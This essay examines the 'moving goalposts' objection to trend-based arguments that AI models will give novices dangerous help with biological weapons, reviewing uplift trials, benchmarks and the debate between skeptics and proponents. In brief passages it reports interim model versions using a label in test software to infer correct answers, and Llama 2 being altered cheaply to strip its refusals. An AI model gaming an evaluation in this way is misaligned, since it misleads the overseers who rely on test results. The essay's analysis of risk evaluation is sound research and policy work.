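# The Moving-Goalposts Objection to Trend-Based Arguments About AI Biological Risk

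## The trend argument and the objection to it

AI biological risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will help people cause disease deliberately. Most of the public debate concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and much of it concerns people with no laboratory training who want to make a biological weapon but currently cannot. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), every safety framework that the leading developers had published by July 2025 refers to AI biological risk.

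AI models answer hard biology questions better than most specialists do, and newer models tend to beat older ones. Yet laboratory studies have so far found that untrained people get little or no benefit from using a model. Proponents, who think the capability trend justifies serious concern, take these findings as facts about the models tested and expect later ones to do better. Skeptics, who think the evidence does not support the concern or supports it less strongly than proponents claim, raise the moving-goalposts objection that proponents can say "wait for the next model" after every test that finds little benefit.

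### Uplift and how researchers test for it

Uplift is how much more a person achieves at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook. Uplift also depends on the person, so a model may help a trained virologist much more than a novice, or the reverse.

Researchers look for uplift in three ways. The cheapest is a question benchmark, a fixed set of questions on which they compare the model's score with that of human experts. This measures the model and not uplift, since nobody is using the model for anything. In February 2026, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, wrote that despite rising benchmark scores it "remains unclear" whether models help novices. They had novices answer benchmark questions with and without a model. The review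 *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) puts the gain for novices with a model at 4.16-fold, but cautions that this result comes from work on a computer and shares the limits of the benchmarks used.

A planning exercise is closer to actually acquiring a weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes Anthropic's version, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders scored the plans against a detailed rubric. People with the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. Anthropic calls such trials "imperfect proxies" because they leave out materials, hands-on skill and persistence. The Future of Life Institute reviewed seven developers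 in July 2025 and credited only one with a human uplift trial.

In hands-on laboratory trials, people do harmless tasks with real equipment. These trials are slow and expensive, so there are few of them. Anthropic ran a pilot in 2024 with eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. A 2025 trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit either.

Both of those are null results, meaning that the tests found no statistically reliable difference between people with the AI and people without it. That is a weaker finding than "the AI did not help", because a small trial can show a large difference that is still not statistically reliable. For example, if all four people with the AI succeeded in an eight-person trial and only one of the four without it did, the standard calculation for small samples would give a one-in-seven chance of a split at least that lopsided by luck alone. Researchers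 conventionally require a chance of one in twenty or less.

A finding of "no uplift" can also arise for opposite reasons. In Anthropic's pilot, everyone did surprisingly well, including the internet-only group, so the model had little room to help. In the 2025 trial, hardly anyone in either group finished the core tasks, so any help the model gave was not enough.

### The argument in premises

Proponents seldom write the trend argument out step by step. Written out, it looks like this:

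1. Scores on tests of biological capability are rising from model to model.
2. Present models fall short of giving dangerous uplift.
3. The rise will continue.
4. Therefore a coming model will give dangerous uplift.

The trend argument appears in passing remarks as much as in formal papers. Deanna Lee, hosting *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the American policy research organisation RAND, said that scientists had used AI to design entirely new viruses. Although the viruses infect bacteria and not people, she called the result "yet another powerful warning sign" because she worries about where the work leads.

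As written, the conclusion does not follow, because scores could climb for years without any novice getting further at the bench. The argument also has to assume, between premises 3 and 4, that whatever raises the scores also raises what people can do with a model's help, and that this rise can reach the dangerous level. Most of the dispute is about this unstated step. Null results seem not to weaken the argument because premise 2 already leads us to expect them. They can count against the argument only by counting against the unstated step.

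The argument also includes no date. "A coming model" could be one released next spring or one released in 2040, and the difference matters a great deal for policy. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology, told the Hindustan Times that "we don't know exactly how fast AI capabilities in biology will advance", and concluded that defences should be built now. That is a reason to prepare under uncertainty, which is a more modest claim than premise 3.

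Premise 2 has become harder to state without qualification during 2026. For novices, developers mostly still accept it in some form. Anthropic described the help that its Claude Sonnet 5 gives to people who otherwise couldn't make biological weapons as "limited", but was less sure about people who already have expertise. In June, Anthropic judged that its stronger Claude Mythos 5 does not cross the company's threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It added that the version without safeguards can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. According to *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how models should refuse dangerous biology requests, Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level, though Gemini 3 Pro reached the company's alert threshold.

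So the premise is best supported for untrained people, and findings about experts should not be used to make the trend argument about novices seem more urgent. Public statements often present the two together.

### Where biology benchmarks stand in late 2026

Premise 1 has the most data behind it, and the evidence proponents cite most often is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, introduced the test in spring 2025. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, some with images. Each question offers four to ten statements, and a response earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones, so guessing rarely works. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1 percent, and Anthropic notes that their questions were in their own specialities.

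Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of those experts in 2025. The result surprised the test's makers, who had written it to probe knowledge that people gain from lab work. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 52.0 percent, higher than every expert who had taken the test; SecureBio (2026) noted that only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done this before. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 54 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the company's flagship model, reported 55.78 percent for Astra. SecureBio's own run, which leaves out questions the model refuses, gave 57.8 percent.

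VCT is the cleanest rising line in the field. The other tests that OpenAI uses to judge help for novices are messier.

| Test (OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra) | Score | Score if refusals count as correct | Expert yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended (errors in published protocols) | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
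| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

Astra remains below the expert yardstick on ProtocolQA by either count. It passes the tacit knowledge test only if every refusal counts as a right answer, which is a deliberately cautious convention. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training that makes Astra refuse more, so a capability trend plotted from those adjusted scores would partly reflect refusals. OpenAI still treats Astra as "High", its label for models that could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats, and describes this as a precaution.

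Some trend lines are flat or falling. On World-Class Bio, SecureBio's test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, Astra scored 61.6 percent, compared with 67.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models were level on SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens. OpenAI also runs four tests of biological design to assess the separate question of whether a model could help an expert create something new, and Astra crossed none of the thresholds. On one of them, predicting how variants of a viral shell will behave, Astra scored 0.528 and Sol scored 0.529. On another, about a human protein, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60.

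Tests also become less useful as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models mostly scored below experts on the public multiple-choice biology benchmarks in early 2023, then approached perfect scores so quickly that most of the benchmarks stopped being informative. VCT was then an exception. OpenAI now thinks two of the four tests in the table may be saturated and is considering retiring them. It has already retired two older design tests and introduced three new ones, with thresholds that it calls preliminary and expects to revise. It has decent reasons for these changes. In one retired test, for example, some interim versions of the model had used a label in the test software to work out how many answers were correct. Still, when both the tests and the thresholds change from one model to the next, a skeptic will see the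 same pattern of moving goalposts.

Newer benchmarks have models use software tools instead of answering questions. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with experienced biologists on three practical molecular biology tasks done on a computer. Every agent tested beat the median biologist on all three, but the agents were weakest where there was no published method to follow. In October, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found a similar unevenness, with models giving stronger answers to biology questions but still having trouble designing a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) from start to finish.

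Premise 1 is true of most question benchmarks over a span of years, but not reliably from one model to the next. It is least informative about the most important question, which is whether a model expands harmful capabilities. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) wrote in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio's work that year centred on moving past "does the model know biology" to that question. The people who build the benchmarks evidently do not think a high score answers it.

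### Why both sides argue from proxies

For most hazards, researchers could count past accidents instead of relying on tests, but there have been too few biological attacks for that. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that there have been "less than a couple dozen" in all of history, whereas people who study cyberattacks have an enormous sample of successes and failures. With so few cases, she said, it is hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge is even what stops people.

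A few years without an attack are also weak evidence that AI has not raised the risk. If attacks came at random, once every four years on average, and AI then doubled the rate, the chance of a year with no attack would fall from about 78 percent to about 61 percent. One such year would therefore do little to show whether the rate had doubled.

Even when real cases turn up, they are hard to interpret. Police in India investigated a suspected plot in 2025 in which a doctor and others allegedly used chatbots to look up information about the poison ricin. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian report that relays The Guardian, says it is unclear whether the chatbots' answers contributed anything. Settling that would require knowing what the same people would have managed with a search engine. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, which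 would mean asking novices to make an actual weapon. Researchers use benchmarks, planning exercises and trials with harmless organisms instead, so each side can always say the other's evidence measures the wrong thing.

### The three charges

"Moving the goalposts" bundles together several complaints that stand or fall separately.

The most serious objection is that no possible result counts against the claim. Its proponents can say that the danger has arrived if a trial finds uplift, and that it will arrive with the next model if the trial finds none. Skeptics can point to a footnote in which Anthropic discusses a 2023 experiment that found no significant difference between attack plans written with a model and plans written with the internet alone. Anthropic answers that models had become substantially better by mid-2025 and now show "clearer warning signs". It had evidence for this beyond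 rising scores, because it had run a similar planning exercise on the newer models and this time the model did help. But Anthropic's own laboratory pilot fits the objection better. The pilot found no uplift, yet Anthropic concluded, with heavy caveats about the size of the study, that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than many had suggested, which if anything makes the worry larger.

Another complaint is that proponents explain the result only after they know it. After the 2025 laboratory trial, SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. That may well be why the novices benefited so little from the models. A better model could fix this fault, so the explanation leaves the forecast intact. An explanation offered after the result can still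 be correct, but it needs to be checked for whether anyone had named the cause before the data came in, and whether it leads to a prediction that the next trial could disprove.

The last charge is that nobody has said beforehand what result would lower their estimate. OpenAI comes close when it writes of its "High" classification that "additional validation from wet-lab uplift studies may ultimately change this conclusion". OpenAI concedes here that a laboratory study could count, but doesn't specify what size of study, kind of participant or result would be enough.

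One form of the objection can apply to a proponent without the others. Someone may hold a view that a good trial could refute but never have said so in public, which is a failure of disclosure rather than of logic. Someone else may name a disconfirming result in advance and then, when it occurs, find a reason why it does not apply.

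## The skeptics' case: a claim that no result can count against

The fullest statement of the objection is *Propaganda or Science* (1a3orn, 2023), a pseudonymous essay published in November 2023, about three months before RAND and OpenAI published controlled studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. 1a3orn examined a policy paper from the Center for the Governance of AI, whose authors thought some future models might be too dangerous for developers to release openly. Releasing a model openly means publishing its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run or alter it. The policy paper gave biological weapons as one of its reasons, and 1a3orn followed every citation on that point to check the evidence.

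### Substitution and blockers

1a3orn began with the principle of substitution, under which open models add to the danger only if they supply information that people can't easily get elsewhere. Uplift depends on the same comparison, so a useful study needs a control group that attempts the task with the internet but without the model.

The blocker principle requires that a lack of information be what stops people from making a weapon. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control the uranium without restricting physics textbooks. 1a3orn reasoned that if obstacles other than information make up 99.9 percent of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a model can remove only the remaining 0.1 percent.

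That arithmetic understates what a model could do, because a person has to clear every obstacle and the chances multiply. Suppose one person in ten could get past the information stage and one in a thousand could get past everything else. If the two are unrelated, one person in ten thousand would succeed. A model that removed the information stage completely would raise that to one in a thousand, a tenfold increase, even though information was the much smaller obstacle. The principle still holds in a weaker form. The effect of a better chatbot depends on how many people lack only the information, and if hardly anyone does, the effect is small.

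### Where the citations led

1a3orn thought the best evidence came from Anthropic, which had worked with biosecurity experts for more than 150 hours. Anthropic judged that models without safeguards could help a bad actor work faster than the internet alone would, and that this effect was probably small but might become serious within two or three years. 1a3orn counted this as "more than zero evidence". But Anthropic published its conclusion without its data, so outsiders couldn't tell how it made the comparison.

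The scientific papers offered less. One was an overview with no experiments, whose author described the risks as "still largely speculative". The other, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), described an experiment run as a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three groups of three or four students without scientific training had one hour to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four possible pandemic viruses and pointed the students towards published methods. Soice and colleagues concluded that once someone credibly identifies a virus as able to cause a pandemic, language models will put it within reach of a great many people, including those who have barely trained in a laboratory or never have.

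The exercise had no control group of students using only a search engine. 1a3orn did a few searches and thought most of the alarming material was easy to find. Yet the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had cited the exercise as evidence that AI would let more people commit bioterrorism, and the overview also relied on it. Sources that looked independent often rested on this one exercise with about ten students.

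Some of the same researchers published a second exercise while 1a3orn was writing. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, to pose as bioterrorists and try to learn how to obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. The researchers chose that virus because most people now have some immunity to its descendants. Each participant questioned two versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The version with its normal safeguards almost always refused, while the second, which other developers had altered to ignore its safety training, nearly always tried to answer.

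After one to three hours, none of the participants had all the information they needed, though one came very close. The researchers had drawn their checklist of key information from public sources, so all of it was available without a model. When participants missed an item, the researchers asked the altered model for it themselves, and it answered each time. The researchers conceded that current models had "arguably" not crossed the threshold at which open release does more harm than good, but added, "Future models will."

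The exercise did not test that prediction. Gopal and colleagues wrote that they could simulate later models by extrapolating from current performance towards more complete and accurate answers. Their method therefore assumed premise 3 of the trend argument, that the rise will continue, and their conclusion about pandemics rests on that forecast. They did test whether safeguards can survive open release, by comparing the altered model with the original. If the altered model had kept refusing, that would have been evidence that they can. Instead, altering the model cost about $200 and removed most of its refusals.

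Critics soon pointed out that the study had no control group. They also objected that the researchers had trained the altered model on virology papers and then blamed the model for its knowledge of virology. In a revised version, the team said the extra training had made no appreciable difference. 1a3orn replied that the paper contained no experiment showing this. One author agreed that a search-engine control would have made the study much more rigorous, and that the study didn't show current models adding significantly to the risk from non-experts, but held that the main point about future models still stood.

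### The charge itself

1a3orn argued that nothing in the chain of citations, apart from Anthropic's unpublished data, could have led anyone to conclude that open models were fine with respect to biology. 1a3orn accused Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded several of the organisations involved, of paying for studies that would reach the same result whatever the truth was. The underlying principle is that a study can support a claim only if it could also have counted against it. Writers on LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, call this conservation of expected evidence.

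The charge is a little too strong. If the chatbots in the class exercise had refused to answer or talked nonsense, that would have counted against the claim that they can help a novice. But the exercise couldn't have shown that they were no better than a search engine, because nobody in it had only a search engine. The influenza exercise suggests, though, that poor results from the models might not have changed much either. Its participants fell short, and the models wasted their time with invented facts and references, but Gopal and colleagues treated these as faults that later versions would fix.

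1a3orn also objected to the argument that models are dangerous because they make public information more convenient. To show how broadly this argument applies, 1a3orn took a passage from the influenza paper and replaced language models with Google search, imagining a world in which good search engines arrived only in 2020. The altered passage is just as plausible, yet few people would accept it as a case for outlawing search engines. Search engines may well have raised the risk slightly, so the argument isn't necessarily wrong. But it doesn't show how large the increase is, and justifying a ban would require knowing that.

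The accusation about funding is weaker. 1a3orn allowed that Open Philanthropy might have paid for honest research that lacked control groups, but suspected that it had wanted "science" good enough for a footnote in a policy paper. One commenter noted that the foundation had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, where a researcher wrote the paper 1a3orn cites for the view that knowledge is not the main obstacle. The funder's motives don't affect the logic, since a study without a control group is just as uninformative about substitution when the researchers are sincere.

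A SecureBio employee said in the comments that people who work on biological risk have some evidence they consider too dangerous to share. 1a3orn replied that an organisation seeking new laws based on secret evidence must be especially careful with the reasoning it publishes, and should pay trusted critics to work with it. 1a3orn also asked such organisations to set out how they think models contribute to the total risk, and what would count as evidence that models do not contribute.

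A commenter under *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a 2023 post that shared the essay on another forum, admitted that the study had flaws but called it "sufficient evidence" for temporary regulation while researchers prepared better tests. Acting before the evidence is in can be sensible when the possible harm is very large. But the argument for regulation then rests on the worry people had before the study, and they would presumably want the same regulation if nobody had run it.

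### Two studies that could have found no uplift, and did

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) supplied the missing control group in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND study. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers, with three teams assigned to each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each had the internet plus a language model. Mouton and colleagues did not name the two models, which dated from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write an attack plan.

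Four biologists and four security experts then graded the plans from 1 to 9 for feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational grades using the geometric mean (the square root of the two multiplied together), which pulls the overall score toward the lower grade. For example, one team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, so its overall score was 2.37, compared with 2.88 for an ordinary average.

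The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the teams without one averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time. No plan was good enough to be a workable basis for an attack.

The published scores imply a 95 percent range for the models' effect from roughly 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. A study of this size could easily have missed a benefit of half a point. But a model would have had to add about three and a half points to make these plans workable, and the study would very probably have detected that. Because it found no such effect, the study is real evidence of safety for those two models on that task.

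Mouton and colleagues stated several limits to that evidence. Their volunteers may not have resembled real attackers, and one of the models refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. The refusals matter for 1a3orn's dispute, which concerned open models whose safeguards anyone can remove. The study partly measured how well safeguards work, so it provides weaker reassurance about a model without them.

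Three extra teams showed how much the scores depended on the people. Two teams with models but very little biology knowledge scored lowest and third-lowest of all fifteen. The highest score, 5.24, went to a team of skilled model users, some of whom knew how to get around safeguards. Mouton and colleagues credited this to the team's careful reading of academic papers, not its model. They may be right, since they had checked the chat logs and the team had skipped a grading stage that lowered other plans by more than half a point on average. But they offered this explanation after seeing the result, and this time it preserved the finding of no uplift.

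The same month, OpenAI published its own comparison, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It tested 50 people with biology doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone had internet access, and OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 as well. The experts with GPT-4 used a special version that didn't refuse to answer. Everyone answered five research questions, one for each stage in making a biological threat, and graders scored the answers out of ten without knowing which came from people with GPT-4.

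With GPT-4, experts scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness, while students scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects. OpenAI also found no evidence that GPT-4 saved time. Many participants found detailed published methods more easily than OpenAI expected, which supports the skeptics' point about substitution.

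OpenAI nevertheless interpreted the results to mean that GPT-4 without refusals "may increase experts' ability to access information" about biological threats. The differences in accuracy and completeness all pointed the same way, and the study was too small to justify dismissing them, so although a skeptic could call this a null result presented as a warning, that would be unfair. OpenAI's summary, that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift", fairly describes what it found.

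### What the null results changed

These two studies show that research on this question doesn't always come out the same way. Researchers ran tests that could have found uplift and reported that they hadn't. But 1a3orn's complaint can be restated: a null result may be possible and still not change what anyone expects of the next model.

Neither team claimed that its result made future danger less likely. Mouton and colleagues wrote that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to attackers, and that monitoring later models would be prudent. Mouton, the lead author, told DailyAI that the failure of today's models "doesn't preclude the possibility that they may be able to in the future." OpenAI thought that, given the pace of progress, future systems could give malicious actors sizable benefits.

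Taken alone, these remarks are modest and correct, since no test of a 2023 model could prove that a 2026 model would be harmless, and neither team cited its null result as a reason for more alarm. But if the teams with models had written much better plans, people would have taken that as a sign of worse to come, and hardly anyone would have said that it revealed nothing about later models. Someone who would have become more worried after that result should be at least slightly less worried after the actual one. Neither publication gives an estimate of future risk that its result could have changed.

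*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a later RAND paper, argues from historical cases and from conversations with three 2024 models, which its authors judged had given accurate instructions. These models were newer than those in the earlier RAND study, so the two papers don't contradict each other, but the method was also different. Conversations with a model can show that it gets the science wrong, which would count against the claim, but they can't show whether people would have done as well without the model.

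### Skeptics who make a different argument

Many people who doubt the danger don't accuse proponents of making an untestable claim. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published studies and found that current language models do not pose an immediate risk. Peppin and colleagues said this finding supports no conclusions about future models, and that it would be "irresponsible" to dismiss the possibility that AI will increase biological risk. Their main complaint resembles the blocker principle. Studies had measured access to information, but an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and they knew of no experiment linking that access to the other requirements. Laboratory trials such as the 2025 study of 153 novices have since begun to fill part of that gap.

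Some skeptics also claimed more than the null results support. Peppin and colleagues wrote that access to information through current models "does not meaningfully increase the risk" of an attack compared with the internet. Their evidence included the OpenAI study, which could have missed anything short of a very large effect, and an Anthropic test for which they could not determine statistical significance. In the press release for its 2024 study, RAND stated flatly that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024) objected in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that such reassurance went too far because the studies had tested only planning and information. This resembles the error that 1a3orn found among proponents, in which a weak test's authors or readers treated it as firm support for a conclusion they already favoured.

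Al Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, is more dismissive than Peppin and colleagues, and he doesn't make 1a3orn's charge either. He starts from five requirements for a biological weapon that the researcher Milton Leitenberg listed in 2005. Mauroni grants that an uncontrolled AI model could help with handling, growing and storing a pathogen. He thinks that getting the right strain and spreading it effectively would remain big obstacles, and he challenges people who worry about the risk to name an existing terrorist group with such ambitions. Evidence about strains, dispersal or intent could therefore prove him wrong, but a trial in which AI greatly improved novices' laboratory work would not, since he already accepts that AI could help with that work.

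## The proponents' case: a result about one model is not a result about the next

Proponents reply that their claim was about future models from the start, so they did not shift it from present models when the null results came in. They add that a test of a weak model is little evidence about a strong one.

### What proponents claimed in 2023

Most of what the proponents wrote in 2023 supports their case. Gopal and colleagues put the word "future" in the title of their influenza paper, and their abstract warns about releasing "future, more capable foundation models". *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), the policy paper whose citations 1a3orn followed, brings up models that could help with biological weapons and adds in a footnote, "we do not claim that existing models are already too risky." The footnote makes no prediction about the next generation either. It claims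 only that developers should assess the risks and hold a model back if the risks outweigh the benefits.

Commenters under *Propaganda or Science* made the same point. "Nobody serious is claiming this", one wrote of the idea that current systems carry significant biological risk. Another replied that, that same week, one of the influenza paper's authors had seemed to claim that the release of Llama 2 had already harmed everyone on Earth. The influenza paper also mentions what "current – and especially future" models can do for people with bad intentions. So some proponents made claims about current models too, though the more careful ones limited theirs to future models.

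1a3orn did not really dispute the logic. When a commenter wrote that nobody should argue against an eventual ban on open models by pointing to how weak current ones are, 1a3orn replied that the essay didn't make that argument and only criticised the evidence people had offered for a ban.

The longest reply came from a_g, the co-author of the influenza paper who had conceded that it needed a search-engine control. a_g thought 1a3orn had missed why models are useful. a_g called them "basically cheap domain experts" and said that having the papers online doesn't replace an expert. As a newcomer to a synthetic biology lab, a_g had rarely needed to ask how to hold a pipette. The useful questions, which a_g asked senior graduate students, were about how to check whether an experiment had worked. This is a good answer to the principle of substitution, because a search engine handles such questions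 poorly compared with a patient teacher.

a_g also accused 1a3orn of forecasting only the benefits. 1a3orn had written that if open models sped up cures for several cancers, even a hundred attacks like the 2001 anthrax letters could be worth it. No model in 2023 could do much about cancer, so this was a forecast, and a model that understood biology well enough to fulfil it would probably understand dangerous viruses too. a_g asked anyone confident that models won't help with biological weapons whether they would also bet on models having roughly no effect on drug development or general biology research over the next three to ten years.

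Few skeptics would take that bet, but declining it commits them to little. 1a3orn thought language models might speed up laboratory work in the generic way Excel does, and that a 40 percent speedup for everyone, terrorists included, would probably be good for the world. A skeptic can also expect models to help professional biologists a great deal and untrained people hardly at all, since professionals already have the skills and equipment that a model can't supply.

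### Why a weak model's failure says little about a stronger one

Suppose a task has ten steps and a novice needs sound advice on every one. If a model gives sound advice 70 percent of the time at each step, the novice will complete the task about 3 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, the novice will complete it about 60 percent of the time. A small trial of the weaker model would very probably find no effect, and that result would not show what the stronger model could do. Real novices can repeat a step or notice bad advice, so the figures are only illustrative, but a steady improvement in advice can still produce a long run of null results followed by a large effect.

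The same arithmetic shows how the argument could fail. Suppose the novice also carries out good advice correctly only 60 percent of the time at each step. Then even with perfect advice, the novice would complete every step less than 1 percent of the time. Models could keep improving for years and score higher on benchmarks without noticeably raising novices' success rate in laboratory trials.

If a weak model failed because it gave bad advice, its failure is little evidence about how the next model will do. If it failed because users lacked hands-on skill or equipment, the next model will probably fail too, unless it can teach the missing skill. A null result alone doesn't show which of these happened, so proponents need separate evidence about the cause.

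### Rule-out and rule-in tests

Proponents also have an explanation for why the tests seem to produce either reassurance or ambiguity, and never a clear finding of danger. Most of the tests are rule-out tests, on which a poor score shows that a model is not dangerous but a good score settles little. Similarly, someone who fails the written part of a driving test isn't ready to drive, but someone who passes may never have driven. A good score on a rule-in test would itself be strong evidence of danger, but such tests are much harder to build because they have to resemble the real task.

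Anthropic set explicit zones of this kind when it tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. Its long virology tasks required an AI agent to complete every step of a multi-step process correctly. A score below 50 percent would rule out the level of concern, a score above 80 percent would count towards ruling it in, and anything between called for more evaluation. With five attempts allowed, Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one task and 72 percent on the other, while Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 63.5 percent. Three of the four scores were therefore inconclusive.

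The Virology Capabilities Test stopped being useful for ruling out danger even sooner. Anthropic called the test saturated because Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, had already passed the average expert's score, which Anthropic used as its threshold. Epoch AI thought this was probably a mistake, because the best score at the time was 43.8 percent, which left plenty of room for improvement. Both have a point, since the test could still be used to compare models' knowledge of virology, but no longer to show that a leading model had too little of it to be dangerous.

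Whenever a model passes a test, critics can reasonably say that the test was easier than making a weapon. A model might, for example, correctly diagnose an expert's problem but be little use to a layperson who doesn't know what to ask. Researchers then write a harder test, and the same thing happens again. By 2024 some proponents feared that models would match experts on every existing test by 2025 or 2026, and that decision-makers would still find the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions. That has largely happened with question benchmarks, though GPT-6 Astra still trails the experts on at least one.

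This reverses the moving-goalposts objection, in which skeptics complain that a failed test never counts as evidence against the danger. Here proponents complain that a passed test never counts as evidence for it. They proposed a remedy that would help with both complaints. Researchers would start with a trial so realistic that success would justify costly measures, and would agree on it before running it. In their example, novices would try to make a fairly harmless virus from start to finish in a basic laboratory, half of them with AI and half with only the internet.

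Epoch AI's 2025 review covered the biological tests of eight developers. Four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not disclosed whether they ran any. Question benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI considered a low score on such benchmarks reassuring and a high score "highly ambiguous". In one of them, models look for errors planted in published methods, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. Developers described many of their other tests so briefly that Epoch AI could do little more than trust the reported results.

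Epoch AI concluded that this testing did not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. It also concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in applying stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. These safeguards, which Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3, are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use such weapons.

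Epoch AI's two conclusions answer different questions, though a skeptic may see them as inconsistent. Taking precautions against a severe danger requires less evidence than believing that the danger is real. Anthropic kept to this distinction when it called its decision precautionary and said it could not rule out the danger.

"We can no longer rule it out" is still weaker evidence of danger than it sounds. A dangerous model would pass the old tests, but so would a harmless one trained on a lot of virology, so we should expect developers to eventually be unable to rule out danger in either case. Passing should raise our estimate of the danger somewhat, because failing would have lowered it. But a developer that runs out of rule-out tests has learned much less than one whose model has passed a rule-in test.

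### From the laboratory to the written plan

Anthropic's trials illustrate the proponents' reply, because the company first got a null result and later a positive one. The null result came from the eight-person laboratory pilot of 2024, in which both groups did well. Anthropic said the pilot gave no strong evidence either way about uplift.

The positive result came from the two-day planning exercise. Anthropic recruited the participants through two contracting firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans.

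| Group | Average score | Multiple of the internet-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 3.7 (earlier round) | not published | 1.53 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

The range for Opus 4 does not overlap with that of the internet-only group, while the range for Sonnet 4 does. Opus 4 therefore clearly helped people write better plans. But every participant, including those with Opus 4, still made at least one critical error, so the exercise produced no workable plans.

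Anthropic had judged beforehand that a multiple of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's multiple was 2.53, which Anthropic decided was too close to 2.8. The threshold for significant additional risk was 5. Epoch AI pointed out that because the internet-only score was 25 percent, a model would need 125 percent to reach that threshold. Anthropic didn't say whether scores could go above 100 percent. If they couldn't, no model could have reached a multiple of 5 against this control group, and the exercise could at most have failed to rule out danger.

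The order of events suggests that Anthropic did not move the goalposts by turning from laboratory work to written plans. RAND had already run a planning exercise with models from 2023 and found no benefit, so Anthropic was returning to an older question with newer models. Planning and laboratory work are also different steps, and an attacker needs both. Better plans don't cancel a null result in the laboratory, and Anthropic didn't claim that they do. It was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study at the time and said the results would be important to its assessment of the risk.

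Anthropic also wrote that it would be less worried if hands-on skill turned out to be enough of a barrier to stop any novice. This makes its reading of the pilot easier to defend. The internet-only group's success doesn't measure uplift, but it is some evidence that novices can do laboratory work at all, even though the tasks were basic and there were very few participants.

Answering "novices did no better in the laboratory" with "but their plans were better" would be a real shift of the goalposts. Skeptics such as Peppin and colleagues, who doubt that a lack of information is what stops attackers, have little reason to change their minds because of a planning exercise, but anyone who relied on the RAND study to argue that models don't help with planning does have a reason.

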